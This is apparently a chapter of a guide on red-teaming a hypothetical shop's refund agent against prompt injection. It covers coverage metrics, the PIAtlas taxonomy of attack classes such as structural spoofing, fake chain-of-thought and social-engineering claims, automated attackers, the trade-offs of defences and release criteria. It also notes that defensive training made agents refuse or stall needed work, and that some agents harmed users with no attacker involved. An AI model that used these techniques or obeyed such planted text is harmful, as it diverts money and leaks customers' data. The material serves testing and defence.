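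Plotting −log(−log *p*) against the logarithm of the number of prompts gives a roughly straight line, where *p* is the highest chance of success among those prompts. For example, suppose the best of 100 planted reviews works once in 1,000 runs (10^−3), and the best of 1,000 works once in 100 (10^−2). The tenfold increase in reviews shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 3 to 2. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the best of 10,000 reviews should work about 4.6% of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 13% of the time.

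Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method can also help a tester choose between a cheap attacking model and an expensive one that can make fewer attempts for the same money. It picked the better option 63% of the time, while always choosing the option that was more often better would have been right 54% of the time.

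The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues checked them only up to 1,000 times the size of the original sample. Because the line depends on just ten prompts, an unlucky sample can make it inaccurate.

Most of the experiments used the model's output probabilities, which a company that rents its model may not be able to see. An agent's decision to give a refund also depends on several steps, so there is no single output whose probability the shop could look up. The shop would have to run the agent on each review many times. At the earlier price of 5 cents per run, testing 1,000 reviews 100 times each would cost $5,000, and 100 runs would usually miss a failure that happens once in a thousand runs.

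The method is therefore best suited to attacks that many people copy without changing much, such as a template shared on a fraud forum. It can't predict how often a fraudster would succeed by rewriting each review after seeing how the agent responded. The shop would learn more about that risk by spending the $5,000 on further adaptive searches.

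## Measuring how much of the attack space was tested

Coverage measures how much of the range of possible attacks a test included, while the attack success rate describes only the attacks that were tried. Suppose the refund shop makes 9,000 attempts on its agent and 2% succeed. If nearly all the attempts were messages from fake managers, the shop has learned a lot about that kind of attack and almost nothing about others, such as instructions in a foreign language. No law sets a minimum for coverage, so the shop has to choose a measure and be able to justify it.

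### Why a good result can miss the weakest point

An attacker needs only one kind of attack that works. Damianakis and Psounis express this as an inequality. Let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios that the agent survives when a best-effort attacker uses only class *c* of attack. If *C* is the set of all classes and the test includes only the classes in a smaller set *S*, then:

min *R*(*c*) over *S* ≥ min *R*(*c*) over *C*

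The worst result in the test can't be lower than the true worst result, and it is too high whenever the test omits the attack class that the agent handles worst. Suppose the refund agent resists the attack in at least 85% of scenarios in each of five classes, but in only 60% when planted text imitates a system message. A test without that sixth class would show a worst result of at least 85%, however many attempts the shop added in the other five.

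An attacker that is free to use any technique can also miss a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). With 150 attempts per scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of a set of tool-use scenarios. It survived in 36% of the same scenarios when the attacker could use only "turn injection". Turn injection is a kind of structural spoofing in which planted text imitates the format of a more trusted part of the conversation.

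Restricting the general attacker to one technique made it more successful, so it must have left much of that technique unexplored before, and the 60% overstated the model's robustness. So when the shop's general search stops finding anything new, the shop should use some of the remaining attempts for searches limited to one technique each.

### Attempted coverage and success coverage

To measure coverage, the tester divides the possible attacks into cells. One cell might be a fraudulent email caused by a gift message that imitates a system message. People then use the word "coverage" for two different quantities:

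attempted coverage = cells tried with a stated effort / all cells

success coverage = cells with at least one successful attack / all cells

Researchers mostly report success coverage, which describes the agent's weaknesses. It can't show by itself that a test was thorough, because it falls as the agent improves. AutoPI, the attacker that works through a catalogue of techniques, succeeded with 31 of 34 techniques against Qwen3.6-35B but only nine against Claude Haiku 5.5, even though it made more attempts against Haiku. AutoPI moves on once something works, so it averaged about 320 attempts per scenario on Qwen and about 460 on Haiku. It broke only six Haiku scenarios, which left few successes to count. Damianakis and Psounis also labelled the Haiku successes by a stricter rule, which probably widened the gap between the two technique counts.

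Wei and colleagues require their search to reach a minimum success coverage, which is the share of its six threat categories in which the highest-scoring attack passes a set threshold. This prevents the search from concentrating entirely on one easy kind of failure. The requirement worked on the model they tested, where the search found vulnerabilities in all six categories. But if a model resists every attack in a category, no search could cover all six, and a tester who insisted on full coverage would be tempted to lower the threshold.

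Attempted coverage has the opposite weakness, since a tester can raise it to 100% with one careless attempt per cell. To prevent this, the shop could count a cell as tried only after ten valid attempts, meaning ones that could have worked. Even then, if attacks in a cell work 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that all ten fail.

Someone also has to check that each attack text belongs in the cell it was generated for. Damianakis and Psounis note that an attacking model may use a different technique from the one requested, or mix several. For example, if ten requests for obfuscated text produce ten plain commands, obfuscation has not been tested.

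The definition should also state the attacker's strength, since a weaker attacking model made the same target look much safer in the TAP experiments. The shop can check its own attacker on a weaker version of the agent, such as one with an older model and no filters. If social-pressure attacks often break the weak version, their failure against the real agent is some evidence that it resists them. If they never break the weak version, the shop doesn't know whether the agent resists social pressure or the attacker is bad at applying it.

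### PIAtlas, a map of attack techniques

Testers can't measure coverage as a share of all possible attack texts, because there are far too many. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 different 50-token texts. They propose grouping attacks by the technique used to construct the text, because an attacker can reuse the same technique while changing the topic, the channel and most of the words.

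AutoPI works through the attacks in their taxonomy, PIAtlas, which is based on a simplified account of what a model does before it acts on a piece of text. The model reads the text, works out who it came from, recognises an instruction, weighs the reasons to comply, judges the situation and chooses a form of answer. Each of the taxonomy's six classes of attack interferes with one of these steps.

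| Class | What the attacker changes | Example in the shop | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The instruction itself | An order note tells the agent to drop the customer's request | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | A review has the layout of a payment system message | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | A delivery instruction is in code | 8 | 29 |
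| Social engineering | The reason to comply | An email claims that a manager approved the refund | 7 | 32 |
| Scenario framing | The situation or the agent's role | An email asks the agent to play a shop with no rules | 4 | 13 |
| Output coercion | The form of the answer | A gift message dictates how the reply must begin | 3 | 18 |

The last column adds up to 132 because AutoPI uses one more entry than the 131 in the published taxonomy.

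To compare the map with real attacks, Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 distinct attack instructions from twenty public datasets and labelled thousands of them. They found that the usual agent benchmarks include only two to four of the six classes. Spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering were much more common in a public contest against a live email defence than in the curated datasets. An agent with an excellent benchmark score may therefore never have been tested against some of the techniques people try when a defence stops them.

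PIAtlas does not classify attacks by where they enter or what the attacker wants. The shop could cover all six classes with attacks placed in product reviews and never test an order note, so it needs to combine the taxonomy with its own list of channels and attacker goals.

### Counting the techniques that work

AutoPI's technique coverage, a form of success coverage, is the number of PIAtlas techniques with at least one successful attack, divided by 34. Damianakis and Psounis calculated it for two versions of AutoPI and for the trained attackers PIMiner and Climbing the Hill, all against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo.

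| Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full procedure | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, reworking the seed | 529 | 67.0% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 100 | 65.4% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 100 | 87.4% | 21 |

The full procedure has the lowest success rate in the table, but a developer who ran only the version that reworks one ready-made attack, the seed, would have missed at least 11 techniques that work on this agent. Climbing the Hill succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as the full procedure, but more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority.

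AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it writes its attacks from the same catalogue used for scoring. Damianakis and Psounis tried to limit this advantage. Three separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful text without being told which attacker wrote it, and a technique counted if at least two runs found it. They also compared equal numbers of successes, since an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. At 98 successes each, AutoPI's full procedure still used the most techniques, averaging 22.9 against 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill.

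The order reversed on the smaller IPI Arena benchmark. With eight successes each, PIMiner showed 16.9 techniques, Climbing the Hill 13.5 and AutoPI 8.8. Every technique in a text earns credit, and PIMiner's attacks there combined about five techniques each, while AutoPI's used fewer than two. An attacker could exploit this scoring by adding a phrase from every class to a single attack. Before crediting a technique, the shop could remove that part of the text and check whether the attack still works.

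Technique coverage also counts a technique that worked once the same as one that worked 300 times, regardless of the harm. An agent may still be vulnerable to a technique that is missing from the count. Splitting an instruction into fragments, rewording it and appealing to the agent's emotions never worked for AutoPI's full procedure, but each worked for at least one other attacker.

### Counting consequences, methods and environments

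A technique count doesn't show what the attacks achieved. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) instead counts vulnerabilities, each defined as a unique combination of a consequence, an injection method and an environment, meaning where the attack enters. In the shop, one vulnerability would be a refund to the wrong card because an order note contained text disguised as a routine bank notice. If the same disguise in a review caused the same refund, that would be a second vulnerability.

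ASPIRE, an automated attacker, first studies the agent's tools and lists the paths by which outside text could reach an action. In each of eight rounds, a model called the Explore expert proposes up to eight tests of new vulnerabilities. The Exploit expert proposes up to eight more that repair failed tests or extend successful ones. For each test, ASPIRE writes both the planted text and an innocent user request that should make the agent read it.

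| Version of ASPIRE | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploit-only version had a higher success rate than the explore-only version but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. The combined version did best on both measures, so a higher success rate doesn't always mean finding fewer vulnerabilities. These success rates are shares of individual tests, unlike the scenario rates for AutoPI.

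Counting vulnerabilities can also change which defence looks best:

| Defence | Tests that succeeded on AgentDojo | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 89 |
| PIGuard | 42.0% | 84 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 78 |

MELON hardly changed the attack success rate, yet it removed more vulnerabilities than the other two defences. All six broad types of injection method still worked against every defence.

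ASPIRE's count has no fixed denominator because ASPIRE proposes new consequences as it runs. If the shop split "leaked customer data" into leaked addresses and leaked phone numbers, one vulnerability would become two. The count is useful for comparing runs that use the same definitions, but the difference between 96 vulnerabilities in one agent and 50 in another may mean very little if the definitions differ.

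Coverage percentages can also mislead when they leave out some tools. He et al. report near-complete coverage of the attack surface (98.4% of tools and all 27 environments), but the tool figure counts only tools that read information. Among tools that act, such as those that send money, ASPIRE produced successful attacks with 52 of 90 (58%). The refund agent has one tool that only reads and three that act, so a tester could report complete coverage of its reading tools without ever causing a refund.

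ASPIRE's way of recording failures is worth copying. It marks each path as untested, supported, blocked, conditional or already well explored, and notes where each failed attack stopped. In the shop example, "the agent read the review but ignored it" and "the payment system rejected the refund" would be much more informative than two entries of "failed".

### Scoring diversity

Success counts can also hide a search that keeps producing the same result. He and colleagues use two standard formulas to check how evenly successes are spread over categories. If *p* is the share of successes in each category and *K* is the number of categories:

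normalised entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p* / ln *K*

Gini-Simpson index = 1 − Σ *p*²

Entropy runs from 0, when all successes fall in one category, to 1, when they are spread evenly. The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two successes, drawn at random with replacement, belong to different categories. Entropy is more sensitive to rare categories, while the index mainly reflects the largest ones. For the shop's six attacker goals, they would give:

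| Successful attacks | Normalised entropy | Gini-Simpson index |
|---|---|---|
| 60, with ten for each goal | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 60, with 50 undue refunds and two for each other goal | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 6, with one for each goal | 1.00 | 0.83 |

In ASPIRE, the attacking model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a higher success rate on the AgentDyn benchmark than the stronger Gemini 3.7 Flash (42.3% against 37.8%), but the entropy of its consequences was lower (0.593 against 0.903). Flash-Lite used about as wide a mix of methods but kept causing the same few kinds of harm. In the last row of the shop's table, six successes get the same scores as 60, so neither score reflects the effort behind a test.

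Another approach needs no categories. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The tester then averages the distance between every pair of successful attacks:

embedding diversity = average of 1 − cos(*a*, *b*) over all pairs

Comparing attack texts by their embeddings can pick up a new kind of attack that has no name yet, but ordinary embedding models mainly represent what a text is about. Two reviews that both impersonate a manager look different if one is about kettles and the other is about toasters. Damianakis and Psounis therefore hide the attacker's goal before they compare texts. In their work on PIAtlas, they also told an embedding model to represent how a text was built rather than what it asked for. The resulting groups' agreement with the taxonomy was about halfway between chance and a perfect match.

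An attacker rewarded for embedding diversity can also cheat by making superficial edits, as the one trained by Wen and colleagues did. Such edits do not increase a count of techniques. Diversity scores also depend on the embedding model. Across all the AgentDojo scenarios, AutoPI's full procedure and PIMiner scored about equally with one model, but PIMiner scored higher with another. Embedding diversity is therefore more useful for detecting repetition than for measuring coverage.

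### The refund agent's 108 cells

Multiplying the shop's 18 scenarios (three channels times six goals) by the six PIAtlas classes gives 108 cells. Ten attempts in each would take 1,080 runs and cost $54 at the 5 cents per run assumed earlier, excluding the cost of the attacking model.

Chatbot testers have used similar grids. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, kept an archive with types of risk on one axis and styles of attack on the other. It stored the best attack found so far in each cell and altered stored attacks to fill or improve other cells. Researchers call this a quality-diversity archive. It helps an attacker avoid repeating itself, but the shop also needs to record how hard it tried in each cell, including those where no attack worked.

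Suppose the shop completes ten valid attempts in each of 96 of the 108 cells. In the other 12, the attacking model refused to write links to fake payment pages. If the attacks break the agent in nine cells, attempted coverage is 96/108, or 89%, and success coverage is 9/108, or 8%. If the shop then fixes the agent and a retest breaks it in only two cells, success coverage falls to 2% while attempted coverage stays at 89%. The agent now looks much safer, but the 12 cells are still untested.

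A finer division would reveal more about each technique but leave fewer attempts for each cell. The table below divides the 9,000 runs in the shop's threat model evenly among the cells and assumes that one cell contains a weakness that works on 5% of independent attempts.

| Division of the attacks | Cells | Attempts per cell | Chance of finding the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes | 108 | 83 | 99% |
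| 34 techniques | 612 | About 15 | 54% |
| 132 sub-techniques | 2,376 | About 4 | 19% |

The shop could reasonably use the 108 cells for its main score and make extra attempts with the individual techniques that would do the most harm if they succeeded.

When runs are expensive, software testers often cover every pair of settings instead of every full combination. For the shop, this means testing every channel with every goal, every channel with every class, and every goal with every class. The last of these alone requires 6 × 6 = 36 tests. Those 36 are enough if the shop varies the channel as follows, where E is an email, N an order note and R a review:

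| Goal | Command | Spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Framing | Output coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undue refund | E | N | R | E | N | R |
| Diverted refund | N | R | E | N | R | E |
| Leaked customer data | R | E | N | R | E | N |
| Corrupted records | E | N | R | E | N | R |
| Fraudulent email | N | R | E | N | R | E |
| Blocked service | R | E | N | R | E | N |

Every channel appears in every row and every column. With ten attempts per test, the shop needs 360 runs instead of 1,080.

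This design finds weaknesses that depend on one or two of the settings, such as an agent that obeys any spoofed text in a review, but it can miss a weakness that appears only with a particular combination of channel, goal and class. If the agent is vulnerable to exactly one of the 108 combinations, there is a one-in-three chance that the 36 tests include it.

At 5 cents a run, testing pairs would save the shop only $36, so it should run the full grid before release. Testing pairs makes more sense when there are more dimensions. Adding five kinds of customer request and four languages would expand the grid to 2,160 cells, but covering all pairs would still take at least 36 tests, and perhaps a few more.

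Neither version covers attacks that combine classes. Damianakis and Psounis found that the median ready-made attack uses two classes and three techniques. Testing each of the 15 possible pairs of classes in all 18 scenarios would add 270 cells. Letting an adaptive attacker combine classes freely after it has tried each one alone would be more practical.

### Estimating how many techniques are still missing

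The successes in a test contain a clue about what the attacker hasn't found yet. If many techniques have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared at all. The Good-Turing estimate turns this into a number:

chance that the next success uses an unseen technique ≈ techniques seen exactly once / total successes

Suppose the shop records 60 successful attacks, labels each by its main technique, and finds six techniques that appear only once. The estimate is 6/60, so about 10% of further successes by the same attacker should use a technique the shop hasn't seen. If every technique had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, and more runs with the same attacker would probably add little variety.

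The estimate doesn't show how many techniques remain unseen. A related formula, Chao's estimator, gives a rough minimum by squaring the number of techniques seen once and dividing by twice the number seen exactly twice. If six techniques have appeared once and three have appeared twice, the result is 36/6, or at least six unseen techniques. With counts this small, neither estimate is precise.

Both also assume that the successes are independent draws from one unchanging source, so the shop should take its 60 successes from separate searches where it can.

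A low estimate may only mean that the attacker has no new techniques left to try. When AutoPI reworked its seed on AgentDojo, it had succeeded with 20 techniques by the hundredth attempt. Hundreds more attempts per scenario broke more scenarios but added no techniques, so a Good-Turing estimate could well have been close to zero by then. Yet AutoPI's full procedure had succeeded with 24 techniques after 100 attempts and reached 31 by the end. The shop should therefore calculate a separate estimate for each attacker and change attackers when the estimate gets low.

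### Errors in the map and the labels

A coverage percentage can fall when the taxonomy grows, even if the test stays the same. If the shop succeeds with 30 of 34 techniques, its technique coverage is 88%. If next year's taxonomy lists 40 techniques and the same successes use none of the new ones, coverage falls to 75%. Damianakis and Psounis expect PIAtlas to grow, and describe its coverage of the attack space as a hypothesis that new attacks could disprove. The shop should state which version it used and recalculate old results with the current version before comparing them with new ones.

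The refund shop's own part of the grid may also be incomplete. In one of ASPIRE's tests, the attack was in the title of a Slack channel that contained no messages. The agent read the title and invited outsiders to the workspace. The shop has listed emails, order notes and reviews as attack channels, but customers also choose the names on their accounts. If the order lookup tool passes those names to the agent, the shop has a fourth attack channel and 36 more cells. Adding those cells to the grid would lower its attempted coverage from 89% to 67%.

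Labelling mistakes greatly affect coverage because one success is enough to cover a technique. Damianakis and Psounis checked their labelling against the judgement of one of the researchers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a single run of the labelling model scored 0.95 for classes and 0.89 for techniques. Broad classes are evidently easier to recognise, which is another reason for the shop to base its main score on them. The shop can also have a person read the text wherever a technique has only one success.

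Coverage counts can also be wrong because labels are missing. The labelling model's safety filter blocked some of the attack texts, so PIMiner's coverage count left out 10% of the scenarios it broke on AgentDojo. PIMiner may have used more techniques than were counted.

### Failures with no attacker

Even a complete map of attacks would leave out harm that an agent causes while trying to help. The gym-booking and Facebook Marketplace incidents described earlier are examples, and neither fits any of the 108 cells. The reports describe no planted text, so there is no technique to classify. The gym user wanted a place in a class, which is not an attacker's goal. The Marketplace incident had the same result as a data leak, but a test that checked for leaks only after planting an attack would have missed it.

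*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for such failures and check what an existing test set has missed. The system, SafeAudit, uses a language model to list realistic sequences of tool calls and where each could go wrong. An agent might pick the wrong person when a search returns two matches, use outdated payment details, or forget to check that an action worked. SafeAudit then turns each pattern into specific requests from different kinds of users, including some who tell the agent not to ask for confirmation.

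To measure the gaps in an existing test set, SafeAudit follows these steps:

1. A language model writes a safety rule for each case in the test set, specific enough to prevent that failure.
2. A program selects a small group of rules that together prevent the known failures, and a person removes duplicates.
3. SafeAudit adds the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and reruns the new cases that are still unsafe.
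4. The cases that remain unsafe after the last rule count as uncovered.

uncovered rate = new cases still unsafe after all the rules / all new cases

A new case counts as different only if the rules from the old tests don't prevent it. This avoids having to judge whether two failures merely look alike. Across three benchmarks and 12 environments, Chen and colleagues found that more than 20% of the new cases were still not covered.

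That figure is not the share of all possible failures that the benchmarks missed, because a model better at inventing difficult cases would make the same benchmark look worse. Some cases may also stay unsafe because the agent ignores a rule that applies, which is a weakness in the agent and not a gap in the benchmark. This could account for a good part of the result, since the main comparison used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, which are old and fairly weak models.

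The shop could still use the same method to generate a second, smaller grid of ordinary requests. One axis would list its four tools, and the other would list three points where the agent could fail, which are finding the right information, taking the action and checking the result. One of the 12 cells would test what the agent does when two customers have the same name. Another would test whether it notices that a refund failed. The shop could run each cell with a customer who gives exact details and with one who tells the agent to do whatever it takes. Most of the programs that score the 18 attack scenarios can score these runs too, since a refund to the wrong card is a failure whether an attack or a mistake caused it.

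## Fixing what was found, retesting and deciding on release

Suppose the refund shop's test finds that when a courier remark contains a new card number, the agent saves the card to the customer's record and sends the refund to it. The shop now has to decide how serious this is, what to change, and whether the agent can go live.

### From a successful attack to its cause

So that the attack can be repeated, the tester first saves its exact text, the state of the test shop, the agent's instructions and the model version. The tester then reruns the attack on fresh copies of this setup to measure how often it works, for example in 7 of 20 runs.

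That rate determines how many reruns the shop needs after a fix. If the fix did nothing, an attack that works 35% of the time would have only about a 0.02% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.65^20). But an attack that works 5% of the time would have a 36% chance, so the shop would need about 60 reruns to be reasonably sure the fix had an effect.

Severity depends mainly on how much harm one successful attack does, whether the shop can undo it, and how many people one planted text can reach. Text planted in a courier remark affects one order, while text in a kettle review can affect everyone who asks about the kettle. The success rate matters less. Leaking an address in one attempt out of 100 is worse than stalling a refund in half of them, because staff can pay a late refund but can't recall the email that leaked the address.

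The trajectory shows why the attack worked, and there may be several causes. Here, the shop's filter checked only emails, the model mistook the remark for the customer's wish, and the editing tool let the agent change a payment card. Fixing any one of these might stop this attack. When OpenAI's automated attacker finds a new attack that works on the Atlas browser agent, the company retrains the model and uses the record of the attack to improve monitoring, the model's safety instructions and the safeguards around it.

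### Lowering a rate or removing an outcome

Developers can train the model on attacks so that it learns to ignore them, add a filter that blocks suspicious text, or limit what the agent can do.

Training and filters both depend on judging text that the attacker writes. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most such defences check whether incoming text resembles a known injection. An attacker can keep the same goal and change the wording until the text passes. A better defence makes this take longer. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

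A limit in the payment system instead compares the card number on the refund with the one on the order, without reading the courier's remark. If the code is correct and the agent has no other way to move money, an attacker can't divert a refund, even when the model follows all of the attacker's instructions.

The limit also has to be strict enough. GPT-Red cut the price of a vending-machine item to 50 cents, the lowest price the system allowed, so the system enforced its limit but the limit was too low to protect much.

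Some limits depend on a model too. A limit can rule out an outcome only if no text the agent reads can change it, but Progent, the defence that restricts tool calls, can ask a language model to update its rules as the agent works. *DRIFT* (2025), which describes a competing defence, found that Progent became much less secure when the smaller GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4o.

| Fix | Effect on the courier attack | What the attacker can still try | Main cost |
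|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Works less often | New wording | The model may ignore helpful remarks |
| Filter order notes | Works less often | Wording that looks harmless | Genuine notes get blocked |
| Refund only to the original card | Can't divert the money | Other goals, such as an undue refund | Staff must handle customers whose card has closed |

### How GPT-Red's attacks hardened GPT-5.6

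The largest published example of training on attacks is GPT-5.6. OpenAI trained the model on prompt injections written by GPT-Red, an attacker it had trained through self-play. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on its hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best production model from four months earlier. Sol also failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections.

In a "fake chain-of-thought" attack, planted text imitates the model's private reasoning, so the model may treat the attacker's plan as its own. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

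OpenAI tested whether the model had learned more than a list of known attacks. It sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. It also kept some datasets, and all coding-agent tasks, out of training. On these harder tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks, and up to 89% on the best set. Grading errors account for some of the remaining failures.

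The refund shop should pay more attention to the results for indirect injection, since strangers write its reviews and order notes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates for these attacks of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest. Indirect attacks succeeded against Sol about 75 times as often as direct ones.

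A low attack success rate under GPT-Red is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but much weaker evidence that it worked against other attackers. The small attacker that Yin and colleagues trained succeeded in 69.6% of single attempts against Luna and 18.3% against Terra, whereas GPT-Red succeeded slightly less often against Luna than against Terra. The two tests used different scenarios, but a shop that chose between Luna and Terra by their GPT-Red rates could easily have picked the wrong one.

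### Training on too few kinds of attack

Training can even make a model weaker against attacks it hasn't seen. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues added attacks from the trained attacker RL-Hammer to the training data of a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Most of these attacks followed just two templates. The model got better at resisting the attacks it was trained on, but the success rate of one unseen attack family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

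The training did reduce the average success rate across all the unseen fixed attacks, from 33.3% to 19.6%. The shop should therefore compare results for each class of attack before and after a fix. The training also reduced the share of tasks the model completed when it was not under attack, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

As a remedy, He et al. rewarded the attacker for finding strategies unlike those in its earlier attacks, and trained the agent to check each action against the user's request. In their tests, each of six adaptive attacks then succeeded less than 10% of the time.

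Large developers have met the same problem. Damianakis and Psounis cite an Anthropic report that training Claude to spot injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted. The refund shop's fix for reviews therefore needs a retest on forwarded emails too, because an honest customer may forward a fraudster's message.

### What defences cost in usefulness

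*RAISED* (2026) gives an example of how defensive training can make an agent less useful. A user told the agent to complete a password change from start to finish. The original model fetched the verification code with its tools and changed the password, while the model with defensive training stopped and asked the user for the code. The training had taught it to distrust directions in tool results, including ones it needed to follow.

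Limiting an agent's actions can reduce its usefulness even more. Damianakis and Psounis added three such defences, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, to an agent running Qwen3.6-35B and replayed attacks that had worked without them. Only 7.7%, 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks worked again, respectively, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. For a shop with 1,000 requests a month, that would mean 180 to 320 more uncompleted requests. The attack success rates are lower bounds, because nobody rewrote the attacks to get past the defences.

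*ROPE* (2026) reports a harsher trade-off on AgentDyn, the benchmark with longer tasks and helpful third-party instructions. CaMeL, which fixes its plan before reading untrusted text, completed no tasks. With Progent or one of several filters, the agent's completion rate ranged from a few percent to the mid-teens. ROPE kept up to 84% of the undefended agent's task completion and held the success rate of fixed attacks to 0.3% or less. This is encouraging, but the result comes from ROPE's own developers and doesn't show how ROPE copes with an attacker that adapts.

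These defences try to protect agents that do almost anything. The refund shop knows what its own agent has to do, so it can choose limits that honest customers rarely notice, such as refunding only to the card used for the purchase, which is where most customers want the money. The shop should start with such limits and use training or filters for whatever they can't cover.

### Retesting and keeping old attacks

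After a fix, the testing team reruns the original attack, then tries new ones. It should withhold some of the successful attacks from the developers, as OpenAI did with the stronger half of its attacks, so that they can't tune the fix to all of them.

Fresh attacks matter in retesting because hardening tends to stop the easy attacks first. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that attacks that only disguise a request now almost never work on three recent Claude models. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt over repeated attempts.

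One new search may not be enough, either. *Heads of Security* (2026) trained an attacker twice against the same defended model, and its success rate in training reached 53.6% the first time and 87.2% the second. If the shop ran one search before the fix and one after, a difference of that size could come entirely from chance.

The shop then adds the successful attack to its regression tests, which it reruns after every change to check that old weaknesses have not returned. The tests should also include helpful courier remarks, so that a fix fails if it makes the agent ignore all remarks.

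Regression tests are necessary and take little effort to run, but a perfect score shows only that known attacks no longer work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the model's safety documentation, reports that Sol resisted 100% of a set of known injections. Earlier models had already resisted at least 99.8%, so the set left almost no room to show improvement.

### Deciding on release

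A single maximum success rate for all attacks would treat a late refund like a leaked address. The shop can set a separate condition for each level of severity before it sees the results:

| Severity | Example | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Customers' addresses reach a stranger | Code outside the model blocks every known route, even when the tester tells the agent to try it |
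| High | Fraudulent email or diverted refund | The same, plus no success in 500 fresh attempts per scenario |
| Medium | Undue refund | The largest plausible loss stays below a set sum |
| Low | Refund arrives a day late | Developers fix it within a month |

Now take undue refunds. Suppose ten dishonest customers each have 20 orders of $95, all too old for a refund, and send the agent five emails about each order. Each email works 20% of the time. The developers can add a filter that cuts this to 2%, or they can have the payment system stop unapproved refunds once they reach $100 per account in 90 days. If attempts are independent, the shop should expect to lose about:

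| | Each email works 20% of the time | Each email works 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No cap per account | $12,800 | $1,800 |
| Cap of $100 per account | $950 | $820 |

The cap alone saves more than the filter alone, even though it leaves the agent as easy to fool as before. It also limits losses better when attackers keep trying. If the customers send 50 emails about each order, the expected loss with only the filter rises to about $12,100. With only the cap, it can't exceed $950, because a second $95 refund would take the account over the limit. Opening new accounts wouldn't help attackers much, since each account needs a paid order before it can get a refund.

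The cap inconveniences some honest customers. If 60 refunds a month exceed it and staff spend five minutes on each, the shop pays for five hours of work a month, which it would probably accept. If the maximum acceptable loss is $1,000, the agent passes with the cap and fails with only the filter, even though the filter makes attacks ten times less likely to work.

A refund cap doesn't stop the agent from leaking addresses. To prevent that, the shop could let the agent look up only the orders of the verified customer it is serving, and send email only to the address on that account. If the developers can't build these limits before launch, the agent can draft emails for staff to send.

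Someone then has to accept the residual risk, a decision IMDA leaves to each organisation. That person shouldn't be on the team that built the agent, because the team wants to launch it. The head of finance can accept a possible loss of $950, because the money belongs to the shop. Customers would bear most of the harm from a leak, so the person responsible for data protection should have the power to stop the release. The record should state the risk, the evidence and the date the acceptance expires.

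### Staged rollout and new runs

A developer can release an agent in stages. OpenAI first gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). The refund shop could start with staff approving every payment, then let the agent pay small refunds for 5% of customers. Any refund to the wrong card would stop the rollout.

A first month without incidents is good evidence that the agent rarely makes ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't show that the agent can resist attacks, because fraudsters may not have noticed it yet. Once attacks appear, the shop can add the methods used to its tests, as OpenAI does for Atlas.

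Later changes can undo a good result. Zhou warns that new model versions, prompts, retrieval systems and documents can all alter behaviour when the product's own code has not changed. For the shop, this suggests:

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Model version or settings | Regression tests and the full grid of attacks |
| New tool or wider permission | Every scenario that could use it, plus new attacker goals |
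| Instructions or filter | Regression tests, honest requests and a fresh search |
| New source of text | All six attacker goals through that source |

Checking a model's name is not enough to detect a change, because different versions can share a name. In August 2026, ChatGPT used one version of GPT-5.6 Sol while the coding agent Codex still used the July version. Changing a setting can also affect how easy a model is to attack. In the *Heads of Security* tests, asking for more reasoning made some models harder to attack but made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite easier to attack.

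Replacing the model does not reliably remove a weakness either. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) took web pages that had repeatedly fooled agents built on one Qwen model and showed them, unchanged, to agents built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Muse. The pages compromised the new agents more than 80% of the time in all 42 combinations of model, agent type and defence.

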